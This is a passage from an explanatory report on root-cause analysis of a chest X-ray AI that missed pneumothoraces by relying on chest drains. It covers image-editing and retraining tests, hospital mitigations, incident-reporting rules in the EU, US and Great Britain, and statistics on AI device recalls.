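A cause can explain most of a group's errors without explaining the error in a particular patient's case. The model missed 39 of the 60 small pneumothoraces without a drain. Adding a drain increased the number of flags by 25, so it reversed about 64% of the misses, assuming that no flagged case lost its flag. The model would have missed the other 14 even with a drain. Blaming the lack of a drain for any one of the 39 misses, without testing that case, would therefore be wrong about one time in three.

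The man's own X-ray gives better evidence, since pasting a drain into it raised the model's score from 0.08 to 0.64. But this doesn't show whether a model that didn't rely on drains would have detected his pneumothorax in the original image.

Reliance on chest drains was a root cause of the model missing the man's pneumothorax if a model trained without that easy cue would have found it. Such a model might have become better at finding faint lung edges, or it might have missed his pneumothorax too. For now the hospital can say that the model relies on drains, that this lowers its sensitivity to untreated pneumothorax, and that it probably contributed to the error in the man's case.

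### How doctors judge whether a drug caused a reaction

Drug safety assessors face the same difficulty with single patients. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, describe how assessors decide whether a drug caused a patient's symptoms. A reported reaction is only "suspected" until they have done this. They may stop the drug to see whether the symptoms go away (dechallenge), or give it again to see whether they return (rechallenge). They also check the patient's other drugs. They then grade the link as certain, probable, possible, unlikely, conditional or unassessable.

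Erasing and adding a drain resembles dechallenge and rechallenge, in which a doctor stops a drug and later gives it again to see whether it caused a reaction. In some ways editing the X-ray is a better test, because giving a drug again can harm the patient, whose illness may also have changed in the meantime, whereas the X-ray doesn't change between edits. But the suspected cause is the model's reliance on drains, and erasing a drain leaves that reliance in place, so retraining the model is closer to stopping the drug.

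For AI, Balendran and colleagues propose reproducing the error under varied conditions, then using ablation studies to find which component caused it, such as the scanner, the preprocessing software or a person's interpretation. They also mention retraining as a possible response. The six grades seem worth adopting too, because the hospital could then call the pattern "certain" and the man's case "probable", a difference that a form with one box for "root cause" would not record.

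### The objection to looking for a single root cause

Hospital accidents usually happen only when several things fail at once, so a team that looks for a single cause tends to stop at the failure that is easiest to find or blame. Hindsight also makes that failure look more obvious than it was at the time. The hospital then fixes one weak point and leaves others that can cause the next accident.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) make a similar argument about medical AI in *From model failure to system harm*. They trace harm through five stages, all of which fit the man's case: a training set full of drains, a low score, a doctor who took the lack of a flag as reassurance, an X-ray that waited hours for a radiologist, and late treatment. If a radiologist had read the X-ray within minutes, the low score would have done him little or no harm.

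An error can also stop before it harms a patient, so knowing why a model gave bad advice doesn't tell an investigator how often the advice hurt anyone. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study of 16 Kenyan clinics, where reviewers found actively harmful advice from a language model in 115 of 1,469 consultations. Sixty-seven of those recommendations reached the final notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and no serious harm attributed to the system.

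Defenders of root-cause analysis can reply that nothing forces a team to stop at one cause. They can also point out that anyone with access to the model can rerun it on the same X-ray with a drain added, whereas nobody can rerun that morning in the emergency department with a less busy doctor. A long list of contributing factors isn't necessarily an improvement, because a team can write down 20 without testing whether any made a difference. The objection seems right about why the patient was harmed, but much weaker about why the score was low. A good report would answer these two questions separately.

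### What the hospital can change

The hospital can't alter the network, but it can restrict where staff use it. Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, give the example of prostate MRI software that rules out cancer without a radiologist. If the software misses more cancers with one scanner setting, the hospital might turn off automatic rule-out for those scans and send them to a radiologist. A similar restriction is awkward for the pneumothorax model because the hospital has to turn it off in the emergency department, where it was supposed to be most useful.

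Restrictions fail when staff don't know about them or the software keeps showing results. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, devices with reports of incorrect use had an estimated 3.3 times the hazard of recall, although the 95% interval (0.97 to 10.71) includes no difference.

Human review is the usual alternative, but a doctor who has seen the model's answer is no longer an independent check. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians image-based explanations of the advice didn't significantly protect them. Shojaei and colleagues add that people become less attentive under work pressure, so hospitals shouldn't depend mainly on vigilance. It would be safer for the radiologist to read the X-ray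 before seeing the model's result.

Shojaei and colleagues also suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the cases the software ruled out. This is useful for monitoring the software but would find very few of the patients it misses. In the first illustrative table, the model left 826 X-rays unflagged, and 16 of them showed a pneumothorax. A 5% sample would contain 41 X-rays and have a 44% chance of including none of the 16.

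A lower threshold is quick to introduce if the product allows it. Suppose moving the threshold from 0.50 to 0.10 raises sensitivity to small untreated pneumothoraces from 35% to 60%, but also raises the false alarm rate from 10% to 35%. Among 900 patients without a pneumothorax, that means 315 false alarms instead of 90, and staff may start to ignore the flags. The model would still not flag the man's X-ray, which scored 0.08. A lower threshold suits a model that ranks cases well but scores them too low, as the hip-fracture model did at Stanford.

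Changing how staff take the images works when the cause is something they can leave out. A skin clinic can photograph a mole before the surgeon marks it with ink, and a radiology department may be able to turn off burnt-in text. Such changes don't help when a model relies on chest drains to detect a collapsed lung and misses it in untreated patients, who don't have a drain yet. Changing scanner settings can also cause new errors by making images less like the training data.

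Withdrawing the software is the simplest remedy, but the model did flag 8 of the 20 untreated pneumothoraces in the first table, and without it those patients might wait longer for a radiologist. Balendran and colleagues worry that hospitals will disable systems without trying to correct them, which disrupts work that depends on them. Stogiannos and colleagues point out that a hospital also has to deal safely with the data stored in the product and cut off the vendor's access to new patient data. This means closing the data connection as well as removing the icon from the screen.

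### Retraining the model and testing it again

The developer agrees to retrain the model on images chosen so that drains are equally common in patients with and without a pneumothorax. An improvement could come simply from the extra training images, so as a control the developer also retrains the original model on the same number of extra images without breaking the link between drains and the diagnosis. The developer trains five copies of each version from different random starts. The fourth hospital then tests them on new patients, 100 in each group, and the table shows the average results.

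| Flagged, out of 100 | Current model | Control: drains still predict the label | Repair: drains no longer predict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pneumothorax, no drain | 36 | 41 | 66 |
| Small pneumothorax, drain | 84 | 85 | 76 |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 39 | 38 | 14 |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 10 | 10 | 12 |

Of the 100 untreated pneumothoraces, the repaired model finds 30 more than the current model does. The control model finds only five more, so about 25 of the 30 come from breaking the link with drains. This is the missing evidence that removing the cause removes errors. The repaired model still misses 34, which fits the earlier finding that small size also contributes to misses.

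A developer could easily miss this improvement in an ordinary test report. If 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set have drains, overall sensitivity is 74% for the current model, 76% for the control and 74% for the repaired model. A developer who looked only at overall sensitivity would choose the control. The repaired model's sensitivity to treated cases is eight points lower than the current model's, probably because the current model finds some of those cases only by their drains. But doctors already know about those patients.

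The man's X-ray was not among the training images. The five repaired copies score it between 0.41 and 0.68, with four above the threshold of 0.50, while the five control copies score it between 0.05 and 0.17. The hospital now has good evidence that reliance on drains was a root cause of the model missing his case, and not just of the wider pattern of misses. If the hospital had trained only one copy of each version, the difference could have been due to the random start of training.

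Retraining can also go wrong. A network that can no longer use drains may start relying on monitoring cables instead, so the developer should repeat the tests on edited images, including ones with cables added. RoentMod's retraining introduced a new fault, and LADDER's correction slightly lowered the average AUROC. Balendran and colleagues say an updated model must not do worse on existing data, which means checking every disease the software reports. But if the old model used a shortcut, part of its performance came from that shortcut, so someone has to decide which losses are acceptable.

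The retest needs patients whom nobody has used to find the fault, train the repair or choose between repairs. Suppose a developer tests five repairs on 100 cases each, and all five have a true sensitivity of 60%. If their errors are independent, the best of the five will score about 66% on average, by luck. The fourth hospital therefore withholds its final test images until the developer has settled on one version. Once the developer has seen those images, the next retest needs new ones.

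### Who should investigate

Liu and colleagues want developers and users to share responsibility for monitoring safety and to give each other feedback. But a developer may prefer to hear that a hospital misused its product, and a hospital may prefer to blame the product rather than its own staffing. An outside team could hold the final test images and publish the results, whatever they are, though it would still need the retrained model from the developer and images from the hospitals.

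The purchase contract often determines what an investigator can do, so it is worth negotiating for access to the model's scores as well as its flags, the preprocessed images, and version records, and for permission to run edited images and publish the findings. A hospital that waits until after an incident to ask for these has much less bargaining power.

Privacy rules can prevent a hospital from sending X-rays to the developer or to other hospitals. For training under such rules, Stogiannos and colleagues suggest federated learning, in which hospitals pass the software between them and keep their images on site. Hospitals can test a model the same way. Stogiannos and colleagues also report that failures often go unpublished, so other teams repeat them, and that vendors don't always monitor their products after sale. As a result, the next hospital whose model misses a pneumothorax may have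 to repeat the whole investigation.

### What has to be reported, and when

Reporting an incident requires far less proof than the six items at the start of this section. In the EU, according to Shojaei and colleagues, a manufacturer must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes or reasonably suspects a causal link. The deadline is 2 days for a serious threat to public health, 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration, and 15 days for other serious incidents. The first report can be incomplete. The invented hospital should therefore have told the manufacturer about the man within days, long before it collected a challenge set.

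Shojaei and colleagues say that the hospital should also preserve the scans and outputs and avoid local fixes during the investigation. That makes sense for changes to the software or its settings, which could destroy evidence, but it shouldn't stop a hospital from having radiologists read the affected X-rays sooner. After the investigation, the manufacturer sends the authority a final report. If it corrects or recalls the product, it also sends users a safety notice. The manufacturer must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents.

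The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including any AI medical device that needs outside certification. Hospitals will have to keep the system's logs for at least six months and appoint competent people to oversee it. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements for medical devices to 2 August 2028. Products already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If regulators treat retraining as a significant change, a developer could have a reason to delay repairing an older product.

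The rules may change again before then. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because other product laws already cover them. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a separate proposal to make the medical device rules the main framework for these products. According to the Council of the European Union (2026), the European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

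Hospitals in the United States must tell both the FDA and the manufacturer about deaths that a device may have contributed to, and tell the manufacturer about serious injuries. They have 10 working days to do so. Manufacturers usually have 30 days to report to the FDA, or 5 working days if they need to act urgently to prevent serious harm. In June 2025, Great Britain introduced deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days for manufacturers, much like the EU's. Hospital staff in Great Britain can report problems through the Yellow Card scheme. Regulators revise these rules often, so a hospital should check the current text.

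### How often incident records identify a cause

Reports to regulators seldom contain enough to establish why an AI device failed. Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that the reports rarely distinguish problems with the AI from problems with the hardware, the data transfer or the user, and that nobody knows how many times staff used each device without trouble. Coverage is also very uneven. All 489 adverse events counted in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* came from 36 of the 691 devices examined. Even the basic categories can mislead. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, 91% of reports were filed as malfunctions, and the only two filed as deaths described the deaths as unrelated to the device.

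A rise in problem reports after a device gains AI is weak evidence that the AI is at fault. One example is a navigation system for sinus surgery. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* found that the FDA received eight unconfirmed reports about the system in roughly three years before the manufacturer added AI, and at least 100 afterwards. Tom's Hardware's *Adding AI to sinus surgery system saw malfunctions rocket* cautions that the reports are incomplete and don't establish AI as the root cause. Surgeons may also have used the system more often after the change, or reported problems more readily. Running the software on the same recorded scans with the AI switched on and off would be a much better test.

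Recall records give more information about causes, because American manufacturers have to investigate why a product failed. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) compared 162 recalls of AI devices with 43,100 recalls of other devices.

| Recorded cause | AI devices | Other devices |
|---|---|---|
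| Software design | 68 (42%) | 3,103 (7%) |
| Still under investigation by the manufacturer | 37 (23%) | 4,011 (9%) |
| Device design | 13 (8%) | 6,207 (14%) |

Nearly a quarter of the AI recalls had no established cause, though some of those may have been recent. The manufacturer analyzes the cause and chooses the category, and the FDA's role is to check that the reasoning makes sense. None of the 42 categories mentions training data or shortcuts. If the developer of the pneumothorax model recalled it because of the drains, the recorded cause would probably be "software design".
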